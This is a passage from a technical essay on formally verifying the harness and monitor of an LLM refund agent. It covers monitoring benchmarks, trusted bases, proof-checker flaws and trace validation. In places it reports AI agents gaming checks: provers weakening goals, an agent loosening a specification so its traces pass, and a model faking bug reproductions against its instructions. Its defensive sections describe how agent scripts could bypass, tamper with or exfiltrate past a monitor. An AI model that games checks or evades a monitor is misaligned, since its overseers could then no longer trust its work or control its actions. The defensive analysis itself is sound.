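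Tether is clearly better on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but interrupted ordinary work about a third as often. Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, and 17 came from commands, such as a text search of the whole disk, that read secret files.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action and describe it with its abstract actions. The excluded runs include 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs, in which the agent's conduct can be judged only from the content of what it writes. For example, an agent that inserts a malicious change into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about files or networks. Since *Tether* counts such attacks as out of scope, the 100% score results partly from the selection of runs.

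Another 36.3% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena involve background processes or databases, which Tether can't follow in detail. It can detect them and stop the agent or ask the user, but it would also do this for harmless uses. The paper doesn't make clear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of all replayable runs, only about a third of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 6% of the LinuxArena runs were in scope. The researchers had already excluded runs that needed services they couldn't imitate or that they couldn't replay to the end.

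The reported false-positive rates may also be somewhat too low. The researchers revised the policy repeatedly after trying it on benchmark runs, and they don't describe a separate set of runs for the final test.

Databases matter for the refund agent because `read_order` queries one. But the agent's tool calls already specify their effects, so the shop could pass the calls directly to a policy in Lean without inferring effects from system calls.

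### Translating Rust into Lean

A team that wants to keep its existing code can translate it into a prover's language. Aeneas does this for Rust, a language whose compiler enforces rules about which part of a program may change a value. A companion tool, Charon, extracts the program from an intermediate stage of the Rust compiler, and Aeneas turns it into Lean functions.

Suppose the harness keeps a running total of refunds:

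```rust
fn add_refund(total: &mut u64, amount: u64) {
    *total = *total + amount;
}
```

The function changes `total` in place, which Lean functions can't do. Aeneas would produce roughly this:

```lean
def add_refund (total : U64) (amount : U64) : Result U64 :=
  total + amount
```

The Lean function takes the old total and returns the new one. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains that this is sound because Rust guarantees that no other part of the program can access the value while the function holds its reference. If the sum doesn't fit into 64 bits, the Rust program may crash, and the Lean function returns a failure, which the type `Result` allows. A proof that `add_refund` returns the right total must therefore also show that the sum fits.

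Loops become recursive functions, and verifying one means finding an invariant and usually proving that the function terminates. This can be difficult even in small programs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents seven short Rust programs translated by Aeneas, one of which remained unproved.

Ho and colleagues applied the method to SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, including code that Microsoft already ships. They proved that 16,680 lines of Rust, some of them experimental, compute what the published standards require and never crash. The Lean development is about fourteen times as long as the Rust, but LLM agents wrote most of the proofs, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. People still had to review the theorem statements, because the agents sometimes tried to weaken a goal or add an unsound assumption.

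The proofs exposed bugs. One was in a function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. The function combines all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracts 1 and shifts the result to the right, which should give 255 for equal lists and 0 for all others. Because the code shifted by 8 bits instead of 16, it also returned 255 for some unequal lists, such as those with a combined difference of 65,535. It gave the right answer when the combined difference was at most 256, so a test that changed only one of the lower bits would pass. Another bug made a hash function return wrong bytes when a program requested its output in several pieces. SymCrypt's developers found that bug independently by comparing implementations.

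The theorems hold for the running program only if Charon, Aeneas and the Rust compiler work correctly. Ho and colleagues also wrote axioms for some functions that Aeneas can't translate, such as one that erases secret data from memory. Aeneas doesn't support concurrency or raw pointers, and it has only limited support for "unsafe" Rust, where the programmer switches off some of the compiler's checks.

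When code doesn't translate, a team may rewrite it until it does. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) did this with `fold_matrix`, a function that works with many number types. They wrote a simpler version for 64-bit integers and proved that it matches its mathematical definition. They state, but don't prove, that the simpler version is equivalent to the original, so the theorem is again about a formal model, even though the model is written in Rust.

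A harness would run into these limits quickly. The code that contacts the payment provider usually comes from an outside library, and Klaus and colleagues couldn't translate calls to such libraries. The shop could move each refund decision into a small Rust function and prove that it never approves an order marked as refunded. But the double refund came from the timing of two workers, which Aeneas can't translate.

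## What a guarantee about deployed code takes on trust

Suppose the shop puts R2 into a small monitor and proves the monitor correct in Lean. The strongest claim it can then make about its running system is conditional:

*If every refund passes through the monitor before any money moves, if the monitor receives a correct description of each refund, if the compiler and runtime execute the monitor as its source code defines, if the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and if nobody can alter the monitor or its log, then no order gets more than one refund.*

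The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. It includes whatever the "if" clauses mention, as well as the specification, since no proof can show that R2 is the rule the shop wanted. It does not include the LLM. David and colleagues list the trusted base of their alignment contracts as the monitor's code, the points where it intercepts effects, and the contract. They explicitly exclude the LLM.

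### Every effect passes the monitor

The requirement that no effect can bypass the monitor is called complete mediation and is much older than LLMs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The main threat was a legitimate user who writes programs to get at other people's data. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

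An operating system of the time, GCOS III, failed this test. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that check, even when it was working on a user's behalf. One could count the operating system as part of the monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Likewise, if the shop's employees have an office program that pays refunds directly, the shop must either route that program through the monitor or add it to the trusted base and have it verified too.

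Complete mediation is hard to achieve when agents can run programs. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `run_report`, which runs Python scripts to produce sales figures. The monitor allows the call because the tool is permitted, but the script can open a network connection and send its own refund request to the payment provider. David and colleagues recommend confining such tools to a sandbox whose outside connections all pass through the monitor, for example by filtering the script's requests to the operating system. The shop can also give the payment provider's key only to the monitor, so that a script that escapes the sandbox still can't pay a refund.

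In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its LLMs had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI concluded in an August 2026 incident report that agents it was testing had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Those tests were safe only if the agents could not reach outside systems, and this assumption of complete mediation was false.

Encryption can also hide what a monitor needs to check. Suppose a contract allows GET requests, which retrieve data, but not POST requests, which submit it. A monitor in the operating system can see where a connection goes and how much data it carries, but the encryption behind `https` addresses hides the request method. David and colleagues check the request where it is still readable, such as in the tool's own code or in a web proxy. A check in the tool's code misses a script that opens its own connection, so the shop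 also needs controls in the operating system. The operating system can block every connection except those to the proxy, which can handle the encryption and read the method.

Neither level stops information from leaving inside a permitted request, because the contract's events don't record the content. David and colleagues suggest scanning content for suspicious text, but they call this a mitigation, not a guarantee, because an attacker can evade the scan.

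Limiting what the LLM can write is safer. Suppose it can attach a short reference to each refund, and the reference appears on the customer's bank statement. A 16-digit card number has 10^16 possible values, and nine characters from an alphabet of 64 allow about 1.8 × 10^16 combinations, so a nine-character reference can encode somebody else's card number. If the harness generates the reference from the order number instead, the LLM can't use it to send anything.

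To test complete mediation, the shop can run hostile scripts in the sandbox and check that none of their connections get out. It can also compare the monitor's log with the payment provider's statement, which is an independent record. If a refund is on the statement but not in the log, it bypassed the monitor. Passing both tests is much weaker evidence than failing one. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups that test a computer's security by trying to break in. If a team fails to break in, the computer's security is still unknown.

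### The monitor receives correct descriptions

Even if every action reaches the monitor, the monitor may receive a wrong description of it. Tether's tracer made this mistake when it overlooked hard links. Domain names are another source of error. A contract may allow "all subdomains of example.com", but a subdomain can lead to another company's server or to a machine on a private network, and its destination can change. David and colleagues propose translating names into numeric addresses under a fixed policy, rejecting private addresses unless the contract lists them, and repeating the translation at set intervals. Their Lean proof starts after this translation and assumes it is correct.

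Anderson's concept also presupposes that the system knows who each user is, which an email address typed into a chat doesn't establish.

The best evidence on how such mismatches arise comes from ordinary verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each has a verified core and a "shim layer" of unverified code that connects the core to the network and the disk. The researchers found 16 bugs:

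| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | One request from a client ran as several commands |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success although the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A server could execute the same request twice without violating the specification |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The first example comes from Verdi, which separated commands with line breaks but didn't distinguish these from line breaks inside a command's arguments. Suppose the shop's monitor sent approved calls to the payment tool in the same format, and each call included the customer's stated reason for the refund. A customer could write a reason that contains a line break followed by `pay 1077`. The payment tool would treat that line as a second command and pay two refunds, although the monitor had approved only one.

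Another Verdi bug could make the monitor lose its saved state. When a Verdi server restarted after a crash, it treated any failure to open its saved data as if no data existed. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could therefore make it start over from its initial state. A monitor with this bug might restart with an empty list of past refunds and approve them all again.

The specification bug concerns almost the same requirement as R2. IronFleet's servers discarded repeated requests, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the proofs still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness doesn't include executing each request exactly once.

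Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit that tests only the code around the verified core. It duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and makes operating system calls fail. Together with some checks on specifications and verification tools, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it with these bugs in mind, so it may do worse on another system. The approach still takes little effort, because the interface is typically a few hundred lines long.

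### The compiler and runtime are right

A theorem about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly and the runtime, which manages memory and files, works as expected. One Verdi bug was in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each missing log entry, so a server that had fallen behind by more than 500,000 requests made another server run out of stack memory and crash. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory needed to compute it. The function `run` in the proof of R2 calls itself in the same way, so it could also crash on a very long list of outputs, although `r2` would still be true.

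kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, the verified Lean version of zlib. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and told the agent to look for bugs. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs. In about 19 hours and 105 million executions they found two faults, both outside the proofs.

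One fault was a missing requirement. Nobody had proved anything about Lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the size of a compressed file from the archive and requests that much memory without comparing it with the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive that lists a compressed file's size as several exabytes makes the program crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. Sizes are 64-bit numbers, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but may write far more, overwriting neighbouring memory, which in a monitor written in Lean might hold the list of refunds. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to a test release of 11 April 2026, and any program that reads a length from an untrusted file could trigger it.

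The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is weak evidence for the value of the proofs, because Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. Older evidence on compilers is more direct. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, of which 11 were in CompCert, a verified compiler. According to kirancodes.me, CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end, and none were in the verified optimisation passes.

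The shop can rely less on the runtime by limiting the length of every input before the monitor reads it and by fuzzing the compiled monitor as well as the source.

### The proof checker is right

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows how a compiler fault can lead to a false theorem. Lean has a low-level function that extracts part of a string. When the function is called to extract one byte from a position far beyond the end of the string, its logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

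Proofs normally use only the definition, but the tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The researchers combined the two results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from this contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem. The flaw affects all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in the first release candidate of 4.34.0.

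Lean's kernel worked correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. A careful reader could have noticed that axiom, because the command `#print axioms` lists it. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, already banned `native_decide` (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Independent checkers can't accept proofs that use `native_decide`, because they have no access to Lean's compiler (The Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*).

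But a deployed monitor could be affected even if its proof never used `native_decide`. Suppose the monitor used this string function to extract the order number from a tool call. The theorem would be about the function's definition, but the shop would be running the compiled version. The monitor could then misread the call even though an independent checker had correctly accepted the proof, because rechecking a proof protects against errors in the first checker but not in the compiler.

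In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults in the kernel, each of which let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that the malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible.

The other was more serious. According to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, which turned out to exploit a bug in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. These are data types defined using other data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. Lean 4 added them to the kernel, according to *Lean4Lean* (2024). The developers published a fix an hour after receiving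 a minimal example.

Lean's strictest check uses a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves this exact statement, and replays it through the kernel. It can also run nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. The Collatz exploit worked even against comparator. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in The Lean Language Reference, reports that nanoda didn't have the fault this exploit used but had a different one, and that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both.

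A second checker still helps, because an accidental error is unlikely to pass two checkers with different faults. It helps less if the two share code. According to Lean's catalogue of checkers, Lean4Lean is derived from the official kernel and probably has some of the same bugs. A user who wants nanoda as the second checker also has to turn it on, because it is optional and is off in the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

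Computer Things wrote in October 2025 that bugs in provers are far rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong. This is probably still true of proofs written in good faith, because the flaws of 2026 took deliberate effort to exploit. But LLMs now write many proofs, and an LLM that tries everything to get a proof accepted might find such a flaw without anyone intending it. The Lean Language Reference therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

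The programs around a checker also need testing. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output. If a second message reported that the prover had crashed, the tool missed it and would accept any program, even one that asserted `false`. Developers can guard against this by adding a false theorem to every build and stopping the release if the tools accept it.

### Nobody can alter the monitor

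The agent may tamper with the monitor. If `run_report` runs its scripts under the same user account as the monitor, a script can edit the policy, stop the monitor or empty its log. The shop can run the monitor on a separate machine that the agent can't write to, and sign the policy so that the monitor rejects an edited copy. The monitor should also refuse all refunds when its log is missing. To test these protections, the shop can run scripts that attempt each kind of tampering.

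Someone may also alter the monitor before the shop installs it. Anderson warned that a developer could build trap doors, or hidden ways around the controls, into a system or its compiler. He recommended putting the security functions into a few modules, written by vetted people in a secure environment, and either certifying the compiler or checking its output independently.

Authorised changes can disable a monitor too. For example, a developer might add a second agent, or move a failed component to a server from which payments go straight to the provider. David and colleagues prove that a contract continues to hold through any series of changes if the monitor is in place at the start and every change keeps it in place. The theorem doesn't show that any particular change keeps the monitor in place, so the shop has to check each one.

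### Whether such a guarantee is hollow

A critic might call this guarantee hollow because it holds only if everything else works. If each of the five premises had an independent 95% chance of holding, all five would hold only 77% of the time. Attackers will also look for weaknesses in the parts the proof leaves out, where Fonseca and colleagues and the zlib fuzzers found their bugs.

However, most of these premises also apply without verification. A team that verifies nothing still depends on its compiler, on complete mediation and on a monitor that nobody has altered, and it also depends on the monitor's code being free of bugs. With a proof, a bug in the code can break R2 only if the specification or the verification tools also have a fault that hides that bug. A flaw in Lean's kernel does no harm by itself if the monitor is correct.

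Fonseca and colleagues believe that this redundancy helps explain why they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They counted 555 bugs in one year of reports for four unverified systems, and 12 of those were protocol bugs. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

Stating the premises explicitly also lets different people check different ones. An accountant can compare the log with the payment provider's statement, and a security team can attack the sandbox, and neither needs to understand the proof. Some premises are much easier to check than others. Running a second proof checker is simple, but nobody can list every way out of a computer on which an agent may run any program. An audit also goes out of date. Computer Things points out that a vendor may change its interface long after the proof is finished.

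The critic is therefore right about some systems, such as a coding agent with a terminal and open internet access. But the refund agent has four narrow tools, and only the monitor holds the payment key, so the shop can check most of what its guarantee depends on. The proof also covers every message a customer might write, which no audit could do.

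## Testing code against its formal model

The shop checks the premises of its guarantee for one version of the harness, which developers then change. Drift is the growing mismatch between a formal artifact and the code it describes when only one of them changes. A proof doesn't reveal drift, because a theorem about `CheckAndPay` stays true however the Python code changes.

Tests can detect drift by comparing the running code with the formal model in either direction. Trace validation records what the code did and checks whether the formal model allows it. Replay takes a behaviour that the formal model allows and checks whether the code can produce it, as AgentRFC's tests do with counterexamples. Suppose a change to the harness accidentally disconnects `refuse_refund`. Trace validation won't detect this, because the formal model allows runs without refusals, but a replay that includes a refusal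 will fail. If the code instead gains a behaviour that the formal model lacks, no replay will trigger it, but trace validation can detect it.

### From a log to a verdict

Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe trace validation step by step. The developer first adds log statements where the program completes a step of the formal model. Good places are those where it changes something that other parts of the system can see, for example by sending a message or writing to a database. An entry can name the action, its arguments and the changes to the variables. For the refund agent, it might be:

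`{"event": "CheckAndPay", "worker": "A", "refunds": "+1"}`

If several processes write logs, a script merges them in the order of their timestamps.

The developer then maps the log to the formal model by writing a trace specification. It contains a copy of each of the model's actions, allowed only if it matches the current log line, and a counter that moves to the next line after each step. TLC explores this restricted state machine, and the trace passes if some path reaches the end of the log.

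TLC has to search because most logs are incomplete. Some values are too large to record, and the program may not have access to others, for instance because they are encrypted. TLC tries every value that the formal model permits for each missing value. Let S be the set of finite behaviours that the formal model allows, and T the set of behaviours consistent with the log. The trace passes if S ∩ T isn't empty.

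The search grows quickly as the log records less information. Cirstea and colleagues validated a 90-line trace of a protocol in which 16 participants agree whether to commit a transaction. With a complete log, TLC explored 91 states. When the log contained only the names of the actions, breadth-first search didn't finish within an hour. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before trying another and can stop at the first match. It finished after exploring about 557,000 states.

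A log that records too little can also let a faulty trace pass, because TLC may fill the gaps with values the program never had. At the extreme, a log that records only the number of steps will match almost anything.

When a trace fails, TLC can't print a counterexample, because the failure means no matching path exists. It can show the longest path that did match, and the developer compares the end of that path with the next log line. The fault may lie in the code, the formal model or the log statements. Often the code and the formal model just divide the work into steps differently. If the code does in one step what the formal model does in two, the developer can combine the two actions in the trace specification. If a step in the code changes nothing in the formal model, it counts as a stuttering step.

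A passing trace shows that the formal model allows that one run. Even thousands of passing traces don't establish refinement, which covers every run of the code. Finite traces also can't show that the code satisfies a liveness property such as R3.

### A retry after a payment timeout

Suppose the payment provider sometimes takes too long to answer, and a developer adds a loop that tries again:

```python
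def pay_refund(worker, order):
    if not mark_refunded(order):      # one database operation
        log("CheckAndPay", worker, refunds="+0")
        return "already refunded"
    for attempt in range(3):          # new: try up to three times
        log("CheckAndPay", worker, refunds="+1")
        try:
            return provider.refund(order)
        except Timeout:
            pass
    return "no answer"
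```

`mark_refunded` changes the order's status and returns true only if the order was unpaid. It still prevents two workers from paying for the same order, so the change looks harmless. But the provider may have paid the refund without confirming it, in which case the second attempt pays Ana again. The log therefore counts every request to the provider as a refund. One timeout produces this trace:

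| Log line | Logged action | Change to `refunds` | Formal model after this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Propose(A)` with `pay_refund` | none | A's stage is `check`, `refunds` is 0 |
| 2 | `CheckAndPay(A)` | +1 | A's stage is `llm`, `refunds` is 1 |
| 3 | `CheckAndPay(A)` | +1 | **no matching step** |

The third line fails for two reasons. Worker A can take the step `CheckAndPay` only from the stage `check`, and no step in the formal model raises `refunds` from 1 to 2.

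An ordinary test suite could easily miss the fault. If the simulated payment provider always answers, the loop never runs a second time. A developer might also test the retry by having the simulated provider time out once and then confirm the refund. If the test checks that `pay_refund` returns the confirmation and that the order's status is "refunded", it passes. But a real provider, unlike the simulated one, might have paid the refund before timing out. Trace validation rejects the log of this test because it contains two payment requests for one order, though it can do so only if a timeout occurs in the test.

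With a less detailed log, TLC would miss the fault. Suppose the log records only the name `CheckAndPay`, without the change to `refunds`, and leaves out the LLM's proposals. The second entry is then consistent with the LLM proposing another refund and the harness rejecting it. The formal model allows that, so the trace passes.

The developer can repair the code by attaching the same identifier to every attempt, provided that the payment provider ignores repeated requests with that identifier. A retry then leaves the formal model's state unchanged, so she can log it as a stuttering step. The provider's treatment of identifiers becomes part of the trusted base, so she should test it in the provider's test environment.

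Cirstea and colleagues found a similar error in a version of the commit protocol. The coordinator counted the messages from ready participants without recording who sent them. When a participant resent its message after a timeout, the coordinator counted it twice and could commit the transaction before every participant was ready. Trace validation detected this error in less than a minute, even when the log contained only action names.

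### Six bugs in Microsoft's ledger platform

The most detailed industrial account is *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024). The framework (CCF) is a platform for cloud applications that need a tamper-proof record, and Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger runs on it. Several servers keep copies of the same transaction log. One of them, the leader, sends new entries to the others. Once a majority has an entry, the leader treats it as committed, and from then on it must never disappear.

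CCF's code and its TLA+ specification could easily drift apart, because different people worked on them and the 63,000 lines of C++ received an average of 16 merged changes a week. Before the team began trace validation in 2023, it wasn't confident that the two matched. It had corrected faults that existed only in the specification, while the code contained other faults that no check of the specification could find.

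Adding 15 log statements and improving the test driver took about a day. Getting most traces to pass took about two months of work, spread over four months. Much of that time went into extending TLC and finding out whether the code or the specification was wrong. TLC validated one trace in less than a second with the new depth-first search, compared with about an hour with breadth-first search. The trace specification has only about 400 lines, but the work led to 88 commits to it and 107 changes to the protocol specification. A second specification, which describes what clients can observe, took only about a week because the tools and experience already existed.

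The whole verification effort found six serious bugs, and the team fixed them all before they affected users. Trace validation led directly to three, and the others came from model checking, simulating the formal model and reading the code closely.

One of the three shows how the methods work together. The leader records how much of the log each server has. In the specification, this number didn't change when a server rejected new entries, but in the code it could decrease. Trace validation revealed the difference but not whether it was harmful. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code, and a simulation then found a 34-state counterexample in which the protocol broke a main safety property. A test based on the counterexample confirmed that the leader in the actual code could treat entries as committed too early.

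Another bug could make a server delete committed entries. Existing tests triggered it, but their assertions were too weak to detect it, as in the retry test. Trace validation found the bug because it compares the code with the formal model at every logged step, whereas a test checks only what its author thought to check.

Trace validation now runs in CCF's continuous integration, which automatically checks proposed changes. A developer who changes the protocol in the code but not in the specification will therefore see a failure if a test exercises the change.

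### Replaying the formal model in ZooKeeper

ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed systems use to store shared settings, also keeps copies of a log on several servers. In *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, Ouyang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked its Java code with a tool called Remix, which picks random behaviours of the TLA+ specification and replays them in the code. Developers first specify where each action begins and ends in the code. During a replay, a coordinator holds back every thread on every server until that thread's action is next in the sequence, and crashes servers when the sequence requires it. Remix reports a mismatch if a variable in the code differs from its value in the specification or if an expected action doesn't happen within 50 seconds.

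Replay can only test steps that the specification contains, so the specification's level of detail matters. In the existing specification, a server that receives a certain message from a new leader updates its record of who leads, saves the leader's log entries and replies, all in one atomic step. The code does this in several steps and leaves the saving to another thread. A crash between these steps can lose data, but TLC can't find that fault if the specification combines them into one. Specifying everything in detail isn't practical, because TLC couldn't finish checking even the existing specification in ten days.

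Ouyang and colleagues therefore wrote some parts of the specification at several levels of detail and combined them as needed. To check how servers copy the log, they split the atomic step into separate actions and merged the eight actions that choose a leader and prepare for copying into one. The merged action must keep every variable that the detailed part depends on and update it as the original actions did. They proved that the detailed part then behaves as it would in the full specification. TLC found the first violation in 11 seconds with the merged action, compared with eight and a half hours without it.

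Model checking with these specifications found six serious bugs in ZooKeeper 3.9.1, each in under two minutes. Finding five of them required the more detailed actions. Replaying the counterexamples in the code confirmed the bugs. Four fixes that developers had proposed also failed model checking, each within five minutes.

This happened partly because the code had drifted from the published protocol. The protocol required two updates to happen atomically, but the code had stopped doing this to run faster. Ouyang and colleagues changed the protocol to require only that the updates happen in a certain order, then changed the code to follow it. ZooKeeper's developers merged the fixes.

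Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that replay can miss behaviour that exists only in the code. It would miss the shop's retry, because the formal model has no timeouts, so no replayed run would cause one. But replay could demonstrate the earlier double refund. The test makes workers A and B follow the six steps of TLC's counterexample, and if the code allows those steps, the provider receives two requests.

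### Specifications written by LLM agents

Both projects needed experts who knew both the code and TLA+. *Specula* (Cheng, Pial and colleagues, 2026) gives this work to LLM agents. The agents read a project's code, documents and bug reports, propose invariants and write a TLA+ specification. They add log statements to the code, check the resulting traces against the specification and repair the specification until the traces pass. TLC then looks for violations of the invariants, and the agents try to reproduce each one in the running code.

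Trace validation exposes specifications that are too strict but can miss those that are too loose, so an agent that must make traces pass can cheat by loosening the specification. For example, it could make the retry trace pass by letting `CheckAndPay` raise `refunds` at any time. Specula therefore model-checks every repaired specification, which exposes loose ones if the invariants are right. TLC would then find a violation of `AtMostOnce`, and the agents would have to determine whether the repair was wrong or the code can pay twice. Cheng and colleagues observed an agent loosening a specification of the database Kudu by letting a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. This made the trace pass but also allowed a delayed message to delete a committed entry.

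Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 when the paper was written. Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8. The same LLM found two on its own and three with the standard TLA+ tools.

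The results depend heavily on the LLM. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs. In six cases, Sonnet faked a reproduction by putting the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade. Developers' confirmations are therefore better evidence than the agents' own reproductions.

Cheng and colleagues don't formally guarantee that a specification matches the code or that the invariants are complete. The evidence given for most invariants comes from the code or its comments, so an invariant may describe a bug as intended behaviour. Specula can't use an information barrier like Moon and Varshney's against this risk, because its agents have to learn the code's intended behaviour from the code itself.

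### Cedar and a hundred million random tests

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their outputs. It suits code that computes an answer from its inputs, whereas trace validation suits code that reacts to events over time. Amazon uses differential testing for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. The shop could write:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"pay_refund", resource)
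when { resource.owner == principal && !resource.refunded };
```

The principal is the identified customer and the resource is the order. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. It evaluates each request from the data it receives, so the harness must supply an up-to-date value for `refunded`. Cedar alone can't prevent two workers from both refunding the same order.

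*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a readable version of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. The production version is in Rust. The team decided against running code generated from Lean, because few programmers know Lean and faults in the generated code would be hard to trace. They also decided against proofs about the Rust code, because the available tools couldn't handle enough of the language.

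A program generates random rules, data and requests, and runs both the Lean and Rust versions on them. Any difference in their results reveals a fault in one version or the other. The Lean version is about a tenth as long as the Rust code. Its median time per decision is 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for Rust, so it doesn't slow the tests down.

Work on the Lean proofs exposed four bugs in Cedar's type checker for rules. Random testing found 21 more. Ten of these came from comparing the Lean and Rust versions, including one in an outside package for reading IP addresses. The other 11 came from testing general properties of the Rust code, for example that printing a rule and reading it back returns the same rule. These property tests can also cover code that has no Lean version, such as the parser.

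In 2024, the team tested each property for six hours a day, which meant millions of inputs for most properties. In the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, Pant (2026), who leads formal verification teams at Amazon, reports about 100 million tests a night and says that no version ships until the two implementations agree. The write-up of the talk adds that these tests don't prove agreement on every input.

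The way the program chooses inputs determines what these tests can find. If it generated rules and data independently, most rules would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the code that reports errors. Disselkoen and colleagues therefore generate a description of the data first, then data that fits it, and finally rules and requests that use the data. A second generator produces rules with type errors so the tests also cover error handling.

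*Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) shows how skewed a reasonable-looking generator can be. One example returns 0 with probability 1/2, and otherwise generates another number in the same way and adds 1. It can produce every natural number, but it returns n with probability 1/2^(n+1), so it returns a number above 30 with probability 1/2^31. At 100 million tests a night and one number per test, that would happen about once every three weeks. Ng and colleagues built Basalt, a Lean library in which developers can prove how likely a generator is to produce certain inputs, and used it for Cedar's tests, among others.

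The same problem would arise if the shop compared the Lean function `step` with a Python monitor. Suppose each test proposes ten refunds and draws the order numbers at random from a million. Only about one test in 22,000 would contain the same order twice, so the rest would skip the case that R2 is about. If the generator drew from only three order numbers, every test would contain a repeat.

### From distributed systems to agents

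These studies concern databases, libraries for copying logs and an authorization engine. AgentRFC's replay tests are closer to agents, but their detailed results are unpublished. Estimates of how much drift these methods would find in an agent's harness therefore rest largely on inference.

In some ways, an agent is easier to check. Its harness already handles tool calls as structured data, and many harnesses log them, so the trace may need few new log statements. The obvious places to add them are where the harness parses and executes calls. The formal model doesn't restrict which call the LLM chooses, so changing the LLM doesn't make it out of date. Replay doesn't need an LLM, because a test program can return the tool calls in the required order. The coordinator then has to control only the harness and the tools.

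Outside services make the comparison harder. The shop can log that it sent a payment request, but it can't see the provider's internal state. It also can't replay refunds against the real provider without moving money, so it has to use a simulated provider, which can drift from the real one. An outside company may also change its tool without any change to the shop's code, so the shop's continuous integration won't run a new test.

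General-purpose tools are another difficulty because the log entry for a call that runs a script doesn't show the script's effects, whereas a call to `pay_refund` corresponds to one action in the formal model. Consent in free text is also a problem because, as with Agent-C's `action_confirmed` tool, trace validation can check when the LLM recorded a customer's agreement but not whether the customer gave it.

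Each test run with a real LLM also costs money, and most runs follow the usual path, so faults such as the double refund rarely appear. Randomly generated tool calls are much cheaper, and they can repeat orders, mix up customers and arrive from two workers at the same time. The tests also need simulated timeouts and crashes, because no choice of tool calls will cause those.

The shop can also validate real conversations. CCF's developers leave trace logging out of production builds, which keeps it from slowing the servers. A refund agent makes far fewer calls, and each one already waits for an LLM, so the shop could leave logging on and check each day's traces overnight. The log needs order numbers and payment attempts, but not the customers' messages. If the provider's first timeout caused a retry that no test had triggered, the shop would find it the next morning, although Ana might already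 have been paid twice.

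## Revising policies, code and proofs together

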